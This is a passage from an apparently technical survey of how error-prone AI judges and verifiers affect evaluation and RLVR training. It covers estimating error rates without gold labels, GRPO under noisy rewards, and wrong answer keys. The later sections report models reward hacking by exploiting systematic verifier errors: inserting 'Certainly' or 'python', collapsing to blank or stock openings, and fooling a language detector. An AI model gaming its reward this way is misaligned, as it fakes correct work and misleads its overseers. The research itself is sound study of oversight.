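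The researchers wanted to estimate the share of each model's feedback that was valid, and had human labels for six models. The estimate from the judges' majority vote was off by 14.8 percentage points for the worst model. Much of this error came from verdicts that were missing or in the wrong format, and repairing them reduced the largest error to 4.8 points. A veto rule, which rejected feedback if at least four judges called it invalid, reduced it to 2.8 points, but the researchers had chosen the threshold of four using the same human labels.

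The veto rule's estimates were close mainly because its misses and false positives nearly cancelled. It had a TPR of 0.955 and an FPR of 0.691, so it still accepted more than two thirds of invalid feedback. At those rates, the two kinds of error cancel when 94% of feedback is valid, and the true shares for the six models ranged from 86.5% to 95.4%. If only half of a model's feedback were valid, the same rates would give an estimate of 82%.

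A stricter veto would catch more invalid feedback, but more than a quarter of it was missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught that portion. Letting any one judge veto would also reject much of the valid feedback, because the judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of it.

Jain and colleagues then corrected the estimates instead of changing the vote. They applied the earlier formula for reported rates to every pair of judge and model, using the model's valid share as the true rate. This gives 196 equations with 42 unknowns: a TPR and an FPR for each judge, and a valid share for each model. They searched for the values that best fit the equations and the human labels. Without human labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels for one model, the method did about as well as the best veto rule. With labels for five models, its error on the sixth averaged 1.2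 points.

The method has far more equations than unknowns, but it still needs human labels to rule out alternative solutions. If every valid share were shifted or stretched by the same formula, suitable changes to the judges' TPRs and FPRs would leave all 196 predictions the same.

The correction also assumes that each judge's error rates are the same for every model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this, since it found across nine judges and 39 models that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking therefore doesn't remove its favouritism toward similar models, and a panel whose members all resemble one model may favour that model too.

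### Estimating error rates without gold labels

An evaluator can sometimes estimate error rates from how overseers disagree on individual cases. For yes/no verdicts, each overseer has two error rates and the base rate is also unknown, so n overseers leave 2n + 1 unknowns. Their verdicts form 2ⁿ possible patterns, whose frequencies provide 2ⁿ − 1 independent numbers. Two overseers provide only three numbers for five unknowns. Three provide seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are independent.

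Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a widely used procedure in 1979:

1. Take the majority verdict on each case as a first guess at its true state.
2. Calculate the base rate and each overseer's TPR and FPR as if those guesses were correct.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to find the probability that each case is positive, given the verdicts on it.
4. Recalculate the rates, counting a case with a 27% probability as 0.27 of a positive and 0.73 of a negative.
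5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the rates stop changing.

Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, fit the same model to the verdicts of three radiologists who had checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lung lining. Of the men, 4.5% were flagged by at least two radiologists. The model estimated a base rate of 5.4% and miss rates of 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1% for the three radiologists. Treating the majority verdict as the truth would have given miss rates of only 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8%.

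The base rate rose because the model gives partial weight to men whom only one radiologist flagged. By the fitted rates, a man flagged only by the first radiologist has a 27% chance of having the condition, compared with 6% for a man flagged only by the second, because the second radiologist raises more false alarms. The estimates are imprecise because few men had the condition. The 95% interval for the first radiologist's miss rate runs from about 2% to 45%.

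Two overseers are enough if they check two groups of cases with different base rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, assume that the overseers' errors are independent and that their error rates are the same in both groups. Their solution amounts to four steps:

1. Find how much each overseer's reported rate rises from one group to the other. The rise equals its J times the difference in base rates.
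2. Find the covariance of the two overseers' verdicts within each group. It equals the product of their Js times base rate × (1 − base rate).
3. Divide each covariance by the product of the two rises. The Js cancel, leaving base rate × (1 − base rate) / (difference in base rates)². The two groups give two equations, which can be solved for the two base rates.
4. Use the base rates to find each overseer's J, then its FPR and TPR.

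Hui and Walter applied this to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated base rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. An earlier study of 362 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis had found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

Both methods have a second solution that fits equally well, with positives and negatives swapped. The evaluator must assume that the overseers are better than chance to rule it out. An AI developer could use ordinary sessions and staged attacks as the two groups, but an overseer may well have different error rates on staged attacks.

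### How shared errors distort these estimates

Both methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, so overseers that make the same mistakes look better than they are. The table shows what the three-overseer method would estimate from unlimited data at a base rate of 50%. Overseers A, B and C all have the example overseer's true TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.10. Overseers that share errors give the same verdict on half the cases, as in the earlier example.

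| Overseers that share errors | Estimated TPR and FPR of A and B | Estimated TPR and FPR of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| A and B | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.85 and 0.15 |
| All three | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

When only A and B share errors, C gets the lowest accuracy estimate because it disagrees with the other two more often. An evaluator who weighted votes by these estimates would give C the least weight, even though its vote adds the most information.

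The distortion can be worse when positives are rare. Suppose no action is harmful and the three overseers share errors as in the last row. The method would give a harmful-action rate of 5.8%, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 for each overseer. These wrong values fit the data perfectly, so collecting more verdicts would not reveal the mistake.

A fourth overseer makes it possible to check the model's fit, because there are then 15 independent frequencies and only nine unknowns. If the model fits poorly, the errors may not be independent. Walter and Irwig warn that this check can easily miss a problem, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

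Medical statisticians have also studied models that allow for shared errors. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests, four of which tended to miss the same infected people. When the model wrongly assumed that the tests' errors were independent, the 95% interval for the fifth test's FPR contained the true value only 8% of the time. A model that allowed for the shared misses raised this to 97%. Treating the imperfect fifth test as a gold standard was worse than assuming independence, and it inflated the other tests' estimated FPRs by 10 to 20 points.

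*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found that ignoring shared errors generally caused little bias, even when a shared cause had a moderate effect on two tests. But Kohli's results with LLM judges give little reason to rely on the assumption that errors are independent. On the sentence pairs, the Dawid–Skene procedure chose the right label 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority. On three other data sets, its accuracy was within a point of the majority's. Weighting judges by their accuracy on gold-labelled cases gained at most 0.2 points.

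## Training on rewards with random errors

Developers also use an overseer's verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. A model writes answers, the overseer scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the score is a verifier's verdict on whether the answer is correct, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Here, a positive is a correct answer. Random errors in the verdicts weaken the signal the model learns from. Researchers disagree about whether that only slows training or also lowers the model's final accuracy.

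### How GRPO uses verdicts

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, compares each answer with other answers to the same question:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, often 8 or 16.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The algorithm turns each reward into an "advantage", which measures how far the reward is above or below the group's average.
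4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

The formula for the third step is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If the verifier accepts two of eight answers, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each accepted answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each rejected answer gets −0.58. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

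Random errors shrink the difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers. A correct answer earns an average reward equal to the TPR and a wrong answer earns one equal to the FPR, so their average rewards differ by J. Subtracting the same group average from both leaves that difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation gives

expected gap in advantage = J / standard deviation of reward

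In a large group, the standard deviation is √(reported rate × (1 − reported rate)), where the reported rate is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The table compares the gap for a perfect verifier and for the example overseer.

| Model's accuracy | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, example overseer | Share of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80% |
| 20% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 73% |
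| 5% | 4.6 | 2.3 | 50% |
| 1% | 10.1 | 2.6 | 26% |

The figures for 99% accuracy are the same as for 1%. The share of the signal that remains is ρ, the same correlation between verdicts and truth that determines how many gold labels an overseer can save. ρ equals J only when the model is right half the time. On questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, the example overseer's errors remove most of the signal.

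### Why J sets the direction

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this gap to predict how the share of wrong answers to a question changes during training. If every answer is simply right or wrong, their equation of motion is

change in error rate per step = −learning rate × (J / standard deviation of reward) × [error rate × (1 − error rate)]²

The factor error rate × (1 − error rate) is squared because it arises twice. It arises once because an update can compare right and wrong answers only if the model writes both, and again because the same adjustment to the model changes a probability less when that probability is already close to 0 or 1.

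Only J can be negative on the right-hand side, so the sign of J determines whether the model improves. If J is above 0, the error rate falls towards zero. If J is 0, the error rate changes only by chance, and if J is below 0, it rises towards 100%. A question that the model never answers correctly remains unsolved whatever the value of J, because there is no correct answer to reinforce.

In a fuller version of the model, each question has several right and several wrong approaches. J still sets the direction of training, but the AI being trained gradually drops all the correct approaches except the one it used most at the start. This loss of variety occurs even with a perfect verifier.

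Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on 10,239 Python problems. The model wrote eight programs per problem, and the researchers reversed the test results at random with chosen probabilities. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured accuracy on 594 other problems, without adding errors. The model solved about 12.8% of these before training.

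| J | FPR | Miss rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% |

The direction changed at a J of about 0, as predicted, but the speed fits the prediction less well. With a J of −0.1, the equation predicts a slow decline, but the model lost nearly all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing model writes longer programs, which the training software cuts off and scores as zero. Those extra misses would lower J further.

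### Slower training or a worse result?

Rad and colleagues conclude that errors affect the rate of learning and not its "fate", as long as J is above 0. By their account, a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed, so a developer can make up for a poor verifier by training for longer. Their own formulas for late training show that the price is often much higher. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the error rate late in training is about

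4 / (learning rate² × J × steps²)

If it sometimes does, the error rate is about

√(TPR × (1 − TPR)) / (learning rate × J × steps)

Training ten times as long cuts the error rate by a factor of 100 if the verifier accepts every right answer, but only by a factor of 10 if it randomly rejects some. The difference arises because the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Without random rejections, rewards hardly vary once nearly all answers are right, so the division magnifies the penalty for the few wrong ones. Random rejections keep the rewards varying, so this magnification disappears.

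The next table uses the full equation of motion to compare three verifiers with the same J. It gives the number of training steps needed with each verifier to cut the error rate from 50% to a given level, as a multiple of the number needed with a perfect verifier.

| Verifier with a J of 0.80 | Down to 10% | Down to 1% | Down to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only false positives (TPR 1, FPR 0.20) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
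| Example overseer (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| Only misses (TPR 0.80, FPR 0) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 8.1 |

If errors only slowed training by a factor of 1/J, every entry would be 1.25. With misses, the factor grows without limit as the target gets stricter. The error rate still approaches zero in theory, so the claim about fate holds in the model. But no fixed amount of extra training makes up for the misses at every level of accuracy.

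In the coding experiment, however, the verifier with only misses did better than the one with only false positives at a J of 0.3. Rad and colleagues cite this as support for their late-training formulas, although those formulas predict the opposite order. The formula for the gap explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the gap is 1.56 with only misses and 0.68 with only false positives. When few answers are correct, a verifier with only misses accepts few answers, so its rewards vary less and the gap is larger. For two verifiers with their error rates swapped, false positives slow learning more when accuracy is below 50%, and misses slow it more above that. The model's average accuracy was still far below 50% when training ended.

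### The penalty for leaving the starting model

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, prove what looks like the opposite result, that random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. Their model includes the penalty described earlier, β times the KL divergence from the starting model. In each round, training finds the best model for the penalised objective, and accuracy settles where

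odds of a correct answer = starting odds × exp(J / (β × standard deviation of reward))

Random errors always shrink the gap in advantage, which is in the exponent, so they lower the final odds. If the starting model is right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25) and β is 1, training settles at 68% accuracy with a perfect verifier and 55% with the example overseer. If J is above 0, the model still ends up better than it started.

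The two results are compatible, because Rad and colleagues leave the penalty out of their main result and experiments. Without a penalty, even a weak push towards correct answers eventually brings the error rate to zero. With one, the push and the penalty balance at a point that depends on the strength of the push. When Rad and colleagues add a penalty to their equation, they also find an error rate above zero that depends on J, and it approaches zero as the penalty does.

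The resulting loss of accuracy depends on β. In the formula from El Mansouri and colleagues, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 raises accuracy to almost 100% with the perfect verifier and 97% with the example overseer. At 0.2, both are above 99.99%, so at the much smaller penalties developers often use, the theorem still holds but the predicted loss is negligible. The equation from Rad and colleagues gives a larger loss. If β is one hundredth of the learning rate, 0.5% of answers remain wrong with a perfect verifier and 2.1% with the example overseer, because in their version the effect of the rewards shrinks faster than the effect of the penalty as wrong answers become rare. El Mansouri and colleagues also propose a way to correct the rewards for known error rates.

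For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning also means a less accurate model, even if both models would eventually have reached the same accuracy. After 1,410 steps, the model trained with a J of 0.7 was 2.2 points behind the one trained with perfect verdicts. Accuracy had kept rising throughout training at every positive J, so Rad and colleagues take no position on what accuracy the models would have reached with more training.

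### Can more compute close the gap?

Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra compute can replace a better verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on the school maths questions of GSM8K, with a β of 0.01. They varied the verifier's false positive rate and miss rate separately from 0 to 50%, and had the model write 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. This gave 108 settings per model, each run once.

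Writing more answers helped at every error level, but the gap between good and bad verifiers remained. For the larger model, doubling the number of answers added about 3.4 percentage points to final accuracy. The researchers conclude that verifier quality and compute are not interchangeable.

In a further test in the paper's appendix, with equal miss and false positive rates, extra compute compensated better for the verifier's errors. The larger model was more accurate after training with error rates of 30% and 64 answers per question than with perfect verdicts and four answers. The same was true of the smaller model even with error rates of 40%. Sixteen times as many answers could therefore more than make up for a very poor verifier, although training with a perfect verifier would also have benefited from the extra answers.

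A rough calculation suggests why errors make so many more answers per question necessary. Extra answers make each update less erratic, but they don't strengthen the expected push towards correct answers. If errors shrink the gap in advantage to a fraction ρ of its error-free size, keeping the same ratio of signal to noise takes about 1/ρ² times as many answers. For a model that is right half the time, that is 1.6 times as many with the example overseer, about 6 times with error rates of 30% and 25 times with error rates of 40%.

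The experiment doesn't directly test the claim about rate and fate, which concerns training for more steps. Mitsuhashi and colleagues trained for only one pass through the questions, because rewards had levelled off by then in early trials. But runs with high error rates took considerably more steps to level off, as the equation of motion predicts.

The smooth curve the researchers fitted to their results may be misleading. According to the equation for the larger model, training with a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers would make the model 8.5 points more accurate than training with a perfect verifier. A verifier that rejects 27% of correct answers would add 7.9 points. The researchers warn against relying on the first of these optimum points, which comes from single runs. Accuracy probably stays fairly flat until J gets close to 0, then collapses. A quadratic equation like theirs,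 fitted to that shape, would show a hump at moderate error rates even if errors never helped.

The paper also reports that misses do more damage than false positives. Its fitted equations for final accuracy support this only for the larger model, where a 50% miss rate lowers accuracy by 2.3 points more than a 50% false positive rate does. For the smaller model, the false positives lower it by 4.4 points more. These results fit the switch at 50% accuracy in which type of error does more damage, since the fitted accuracy with perfect verdicts is 61% to 68% for the larger model and 40% to 53% for the smaller one. The match could be a coincidence, because each setting was run only once.

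### Errors that affect a whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied how losses depend on the pattern of errors as well as their rate in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and evaluated it on 90 others. The model wrote 16 programs per problem. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed, with no penalty for diverging from the starting model.

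In the main experiment, an error reversed every test result for all 16 programs at once, so the best programs received the worst rewards. The researchers redrew the errors each time a problem came up. An error rate of 20% therefore means a TPR of 0.80, an FPR of 0.20 and a J of 0.60 for each test. The table gives the average reward without added errors at two fixed points late in training. This average was 0.487 before training.

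| Error rate | J | Runs | Late reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

Losses were small compared with the gain of about 40 points from training, up to an error rate of 30%. But according to the current version of the paper, the intervals are consistent with larger losses, and the results do not establish a safe error rate. The intervals also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 problems, so a new set of problems would add uncertainty.

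At an error rate of 40%, the model's chance of solving a problem with one program was 76%, down from 81% without errors. The chance that at least one of 16 programs worked was 89% in both cases. The errors made the model less consistent but did not reduce the range of problems it could solve. These figures come from two runs per setting and use the best point in each run.

At a 50% error rate, J is 0 and the model should learn nothing from the test results. The average late reward fell to 0.355, but it varied greatly between runs, and the best reward within each run averaged 0.599, well above the starting level. One likely reason is that the researchers added no errors to another part of the reward, the penalty for answers without a properly marked block of code. The untrained model often ran out of space before finishing its answer. Some of the improvement at every error rate may therefore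 come from learning to submit a complete program, which would make training look more tolerant of errors than it is.

The researchers then compared four patterns of error, all at a rate of 10%. The table shows the reward at the end of training, with the number of runs in brackets.

| What a single error reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no errors) | 0.884 (4) | 0.884 (3) |
| All tests for all programs in the group | 0.883 (6) | 0.895 (3) |
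| One test for all programs | 0.881 (2) | 0.869 (1) |
| All tests for one program | 0.863 (2) | 0.835 (1) |
| One test for one program | 0.852 (2) | 0.864 (1) |

Errors shared by the whole group did the least damage, although the size of the difference is uncertain because there were few runs. GRPO compares each program's reward with the group average, which helps explain this. Suppose all 16 programs in a group are correct. If an error reverses all their results, every program gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If an error reverses only one program's result, that program gets an advantage of −3.9, which strongly discourages a correct program.

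When the group contains both good and bad programs, reversing all the results reverses every advantage. If this happens 10% of the time, the expected advantage is 0.90 − 0.10 = 80% of its error-free value, however accurate the model is. With independent errors on yes/no verdicts, the share that remains is ρ, which is also 80% when the model is right half the time but only 62% when it is right 90% of the time. TPR and FPR are the same for shared and independent errors here, so they don't fully determine how well a verifier trains a model. A real verifier's errors might be shared if, for instance, the reference answer to a question is wrong.

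Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but they point out that their design cannot show which kind of error is worse. For each group, the software randomly decided whether to turn all passes into fails and, separately, whether to turn all fails into passes. If only one of these happens, all programs get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that group. If both happen, every advantage is reversed. Swapping the two error rates doesn't change the probability of either outcome, so any difference between the swapped settings is due to chance.

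A smaller test on graduate-level science questions also showed little loss from reversed rewards. Qwen3 8B got 54.0% right before training, 60.0% after training with correct rewards, and 60.3% after training with rewards reversed in 30% of groups. These are the best scores from single runs, and the training used a variant of GRPO.

### Training with 40% of rewards reversed

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar tolerance with a different algorithm, PPO, which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and, for a random share of them, reversed the rewards of all four answers. The model scored 5% on the MATH-500 test set before training. Its score peaked at 75.9% with correct rewards and at 72.0% when rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions.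 At 50%, training collapsed.

Lv and colleagues reversed rewards for whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to have little effect. The comparison by Plesner and colleagues suggests that, under GRPO, errors on single answers do more harm than errors on whole questions. Training that tolerates errors on 40% of questions may therefore not tolerate the same error rate from a verifier that errs independently on each answer.

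Another test in the same paper shows that little of the improvement depended on correct verdicts. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space. Checking the answers therefore added only about 5.6 points to the peak. Reversing 40% of the rewards removed 3.8 points, which is small compared with the whole rise from 5% but is most of what checking added.

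The researchers think the model had already learned to reason before this training, and that the rewards mainly encouraged it to do so. Llama-3.1-8B, which reasons less well, learned less even from correct rewards and tolerated errors poorly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also traces the difference between Llama and Qwen models to their earlier training. After further training on maths texts, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen models do. Results from Qwen models on maths may therefore overstate how well other models learn from faulty rewards. Plesner and colleagues also cite a rebuttal by Zhu and Kang to the idea that errors do little harm in that setting.

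### When a model supplies the verdicts

Both groups also replaced the artificial errors with those of real models, which are unlikely to be random. Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to give helpful answers to open-ended questions, using reward models that agreed with human preferences 85%, 75% or 65% of the time. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' answers. The model trained with the 85% reward model had a win rate 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate against the model trained with the 75% one, and 25 points higher against the model trained with the 65% one. The weakest reward model also gave most answers similar scores, so low accuracy may not be the only reason for the poor result.

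Plesner and colleagues had two Qwen3 models predict whether each program would pass its tests, and used the predictions as rewards. With the 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true reward ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 reached by training on real test results. With the four-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passes, but the smaller one had lower precision. Precision also depends on how many programs are correct, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from the judge's false positives. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true reward fell, which random errors alone would not explain.

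## Training on rewards with systematic errors

Systematic errors can make rewards rise while true quality falls, as happened with the small judge in Plesner and colleagues' last experiment. If a verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer, training makes that kind more common, and the verifier's false positive rate (FPR), the share of wrong answers it accepts, rises.

### How a low false positive rate can approach 1

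Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a question are correct. Another 1% are wrong but contain a phrase that makes the verifier accept them, and the verifier rejects the other 79%. The table shows what happens if training makes every accepted answer 1,000 times as likely relative to every rejected one.

| | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 1% | 79% | 1% |
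| After training | 94.9% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 93% |

J falls from 0.99 to 0.07, yet accuracy rises from 20% to 95%. A high FPR late in training is therefore not always harmful, because it is measured only on the few wrong answers that are left. The ratio of correct answers to wrongly accepted ones matters more, and here it stays at 20 to 1 because both earn the same reward. On a harder question that the model gets right only 1% of the time, the same phrase would cap accuracy at 50%.

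Real training makes some accepted answers more likely by a larger factor than others. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives the condition under which wrong answers become a larger share of the accepted ones. Wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to that share, so training favours them more as the share grows. An update that favours correct answers over rejected ones can also make wrongly accepted answers more or less likely, depending on whether they resemble the correct answers or the rejected ones. In simulations, accuracy kept rising if 10% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell if 30% were wrong, and fell throughout if half were.

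### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira and colleagues deliberately added errors to a perfect verifier and tracked what models learned. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, trained for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, writing four answers to each question. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new questions.

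| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a displayed formula | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects correct answers without a displayed formula | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
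| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers distinguish three harmful outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up almost as accurate as with a perfect verifier. In a plateau, it stops improving too early, and in a collapse, it gets worse. Random errors and systematic misses caused delays, although OLMo finished 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected a random half of its correct answers. Systematic false positives caused plateaus or collapses.

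Systematic misses do less damage because the model can learn to stop using the format the verifier rejects, and its rewards are then accurate again. The most extreme verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. If a verifier rejected every correct answer in some subject, the model couldn't avoid the errors by changing format, and it would learn nothing about that subject.

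A systematic false positive gives the model a way to earn the reward without being correct. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate was close to 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then received the same reward, so learning stopped. The plateaus may also represent little new skill, since Qwen got 53.3% right without any training when its sampling was less random.

The initial false positive rate did not predict the damage. In one test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. This roughly halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the models, especially OLMo, did worse than when it accepted near misses on both sides. The researchers suggest that a one-sided error teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate.

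### When a rewarded habit conflicts with correct work

Rewarding "Certainly" and rewarding "python" had very different results because of what the models wrote along with each word. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic as before, while those that learned to write "python" produced code they could not run, followed by a made-up answer.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a habit's conditional advantage, the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to answers showing the habit. For a single question it equals

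conditional advantage = (accuracy with the habit − overall accuracy) / standard deviation of true reward

If the model is right 20% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.4. A habit whose answers are right 30% of the time then has a conditional advantage of 0.25, and one whose answers are right 10% of the time has −0.25.

To test the measure, the researchers chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers. For each phrase, they trained a separate copy of the model with a verifier that accepted any answer containing that phrase. The table gives four examples.

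| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread even if they were rare, because correct answers also tended to contain them. Accuracy then plateaued. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse if they were common at the start. For example, the model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared, because the rewards for correct answers discouraged them.

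The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as the verifier. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so the "python" error did not harm it. But the same model collapsed at most settings when the verifier accepted near misses, an error that only caused a plateau in the main experiment.

Errors that occur only some of the time are harder to exploit. When the verifier accepted answers with "python" 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the error. This may be because the advantage formula discourages answers that earn less than the model's average reward, and a wrong answer with a 50% chance of acceptance does so once that average exceeds 0.5.

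### Exploits in real verifiers

Models can also learn to exploit errors that nobody introduced deliberately. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which the LLM judge tended to accept empty openings and 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly to blank answers within about 170 steps.

But a systematic error in the reward does not always lower accuracy on other tasks or grow during training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* trained a small Qwen model on 250 Python tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a set of about a hundred extra ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but accuracy on other tasks differed by only 0.2 points between the two sets, and the upper limit on that difference was 0.75 points. The share of false positives stayed level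 after the first few steps, even in a run twice as long.

One likely reason is that each weak set of tests accepts different wrong programs, so no single strategy exploits them all. The model already wrote the same wrong programs before training, and training did not teach it to search for others. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and a more capable model might find exploits that they missed.

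### Wrong answer keys

A verifier can also make errors because its answer key is wrong, even when it compares answers to the key correctly. If the key to a question is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer and accepts one wrong answer. Its TPR on that question is 0, and its FPR is the share of the model's wrong answers that match the key. If 30% of them match, J is −0.30 and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If none match, J is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls wrong keys that the model can produce "active" and the others "inactive".

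Shao and colleagues reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys scored within 5 points of one trained on correct keys on MATH-500. These wrong keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) inspected 20 of them and found that eight were right. In some cases the question had several right answers and the original key listed only one, and in others the checker had not recognised an equivalent form.

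They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every right answer to each question, and compared the supposedly wrong keys with those lists using a script and a GPT-5 judge. This removed 16.4% of the keys and left 12,769 problems. In a final hand check of 100 cases, the judge had made no errors.

Training the same Qwen model on the remaining wrong keys left it 9.0 points less accurate on MATH-500 than training on correct keys. The gap was 10.0 points on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, two sets of competition problems that include some published after the model. Training on the wrong keys worked no better than rewarding any answer in the right format. When given several attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than it had before training.

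The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the correct ones, because the wrong keys were answers the model already tended to give. A developer who looked only at the reward would therefore have preferred the worse data.

The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%, averaged over five tests. Keys chosen at random did more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. This is surprising because a random key should usually match none of the model's answers. One possible reason is that a chance match gets a very large advantage, +3.9 if the verifier accepts one of 16 answers.

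Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set that pairs questions in English with the database queries that answer them, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected examples. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate on a corrected test than those trained on the corrected ones.

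None of the five improved training methods tested made up for wrong answer keys. With half of the maths keys wrong, every method was 3.1 to 7.3 points behind plain GRPO with correct keys, and none beat plain GRPO with the same wrong keys by more than 2 points on every test. One method adjusts the updates for the verifier's error rates, and it failed even with the true rates. It applies the average rates to every question, but half of the questions here had a J of 1 and the other half had a J of 0 or below.

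### What remains of the earlier robustness results

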